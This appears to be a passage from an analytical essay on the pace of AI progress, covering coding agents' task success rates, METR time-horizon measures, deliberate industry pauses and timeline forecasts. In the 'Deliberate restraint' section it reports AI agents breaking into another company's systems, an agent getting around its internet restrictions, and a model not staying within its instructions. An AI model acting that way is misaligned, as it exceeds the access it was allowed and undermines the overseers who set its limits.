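OpenAI measures how often its coding agents complete actual research tasks without help. Its November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code to run models efficiently.

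Naam finds this record much less impressive than METR's. He calculated the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. It was 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly since June than the trend predicted.

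The choice of an 80 per cent success rate matters a great deal. A rough fit of the type of curve that METR uses to OpenAI's two pairs of figures suggests that the length of task agents complete half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The length they complete 80 per cent of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones. The 80 per cent estimates are extrapolated well below the range of the data, but they are close to Naam's result.

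OpenAI's data show both fast and slow growth. The slow growth matters for automation, since a researcher who can't trust an agent with a 20-minute job has to keep checking its work. However, staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make the data understate progress.

Judgement seems to lag as well. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models.

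This is roughly what Reed would predict, since AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. It is weaker evidence for a ceiling, because a model that scores zero on a test may be just short of success or far from it. A score of zero can also change quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in METR's NanoGPT experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no real speed-up, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent.

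### Deliberate restraint

Hartmann's list leaves out the possibility that people may choose to slow AI down, a constraint that became much more visible in 2026. Chalmers had thought active prevention was one of the most likely reasons an intelligence explosion would not happen. Cunningham and colleagues note that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI in research even after acceleration is technically possible.

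In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions.

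Short pauses have little effect on an exponential trend. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week pause delays progress by about an eighth of a doubling. According to the Russian report, OpenAI researchers were discussing the ideas behind a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so development there evidently continued.

A longer slowdown would need several companies to take part, because the most advanced model comes from whichever company moves fastest. In September Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that he made this call while METR was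 examining his own company's acceleration.

Laws could force companies to slow down, but by late 2026 they had done little to limit growth. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September, but it is voluntary. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

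Restraint could still limit growth in AI capability. More capable systems can cause more serious incidents, which may increase support for pauses and laws. Such restrictions could stop growth at any level, including one far below what physics or data would allow. That supports Hartmann's claim that one constraint is enough, but it gives no reason to expect growth to stop near the human level. Governments or companies could also lift the restrictions later.

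### Forecasts

Forecasters who expect rapid growth to continue assume that none of these constraints will bind soon. The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research. The group relies partly on the time horizon, which it called the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the time horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data instead. Mowshowitz quotes his conclusion that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate almost all of it by the end of that year.

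Mowshowitz considers progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, judging by how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Naam looks at how long a real task an agent can reliably finish without help, and calculates that the scenario overestimates this length by more than 100 times. The two measures can give different results because a company could work twice as fast with assistants that need constant checking, but still not be able to leave the research to them.

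Ord expects growth to slow noticeably from 2027, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. He bases this forecast on compute. A horizon of one working week in September 2026 would reach a working year of 50 weeks by about May 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in early 2030 if each doubling took twice as long. Even a slowdown that large would delay a system with a horizon of one working year by less than two years.

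The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 at 80 per cent, and expected it in 2050 if it comes by then. The median superforecaster's date was 2047. The definition is demanding, because AI would have to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation with too little training data, or one that requires judgement AI lacks, could delay the date by years, even if AI had long surpassed people at AI research. The institute also thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.
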